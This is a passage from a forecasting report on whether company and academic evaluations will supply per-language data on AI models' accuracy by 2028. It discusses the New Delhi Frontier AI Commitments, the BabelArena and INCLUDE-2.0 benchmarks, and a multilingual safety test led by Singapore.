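- **Agent tasks:** The best model reaches 80% in high-resource languages on BabelArena by the end of 2027. The chance of halving by 2028 would then rise from 40% to 55%. A size ladder in which the odds ratio fell at every step would raise the scale-only chance for 2030 from 15% to 30%.
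- **Languages with almost no web text:** Someone tests a current model in Ewe, Twi and Wolof. An average above 60% would raise the chance of halving by 2028 from 40% to 60%, and one below 45% would lower it to 20%.

Three of these tests need only an existing model and some paid computing time. They would be most useful if run soon, before companies withdraw the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Will promised evaluations supply the data?

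Promises from AI companies probably won't resolve these forecasts. The most relevant promise is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in India in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise to run multilingual evaluations clear but nonbinding, and the first of its kind. A company could keep this promise by testing privately or by publishing one average over many languages, and neither would resolve any of these forecasts.

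Early work that cites the commitments concerns safety more than factual reliability. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, sets out how developers should test in languages other than English whether a model would help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The paper recommends reporting results for each language, which these forecasts require, instead of one aggregate score. But it also recommends keeping high-risk tests private, and it notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages.

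According to the Frontier Model Forum, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with partners including Japan, Kenya and the UK. The test used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages to check models' safeguards rather than their factual accuracy. The automated graders disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, so a similar test of factual answers would also need human graders.

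There is perhaps a 15% chance that evaluations published under the New Delhi commitments will resolve any of the five forecasts by the end of 2028. Company reports outside the commitments could also help, but their coverage is patchy. For example, Caciolai and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking included no multilingual results.

Academic researchers are the more likely source of data. INCLUDE-2.0 and BabelArena are public, so any laboratory with a budget can run new models on them, and there is about a 65% chance that someone will publish usable results on both by the end of 2028. The Gates Foundation's partnership has also promised benchmarks for underrepresented languages, which could include the missing ones for Ewe, Twi and Wolof. The forecast about wrong answers is the least likely to get the data it needs, with about a 25% chance that anyone will publish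 false-answer rates for a leading model on the FactNet questions by the end of 2028.
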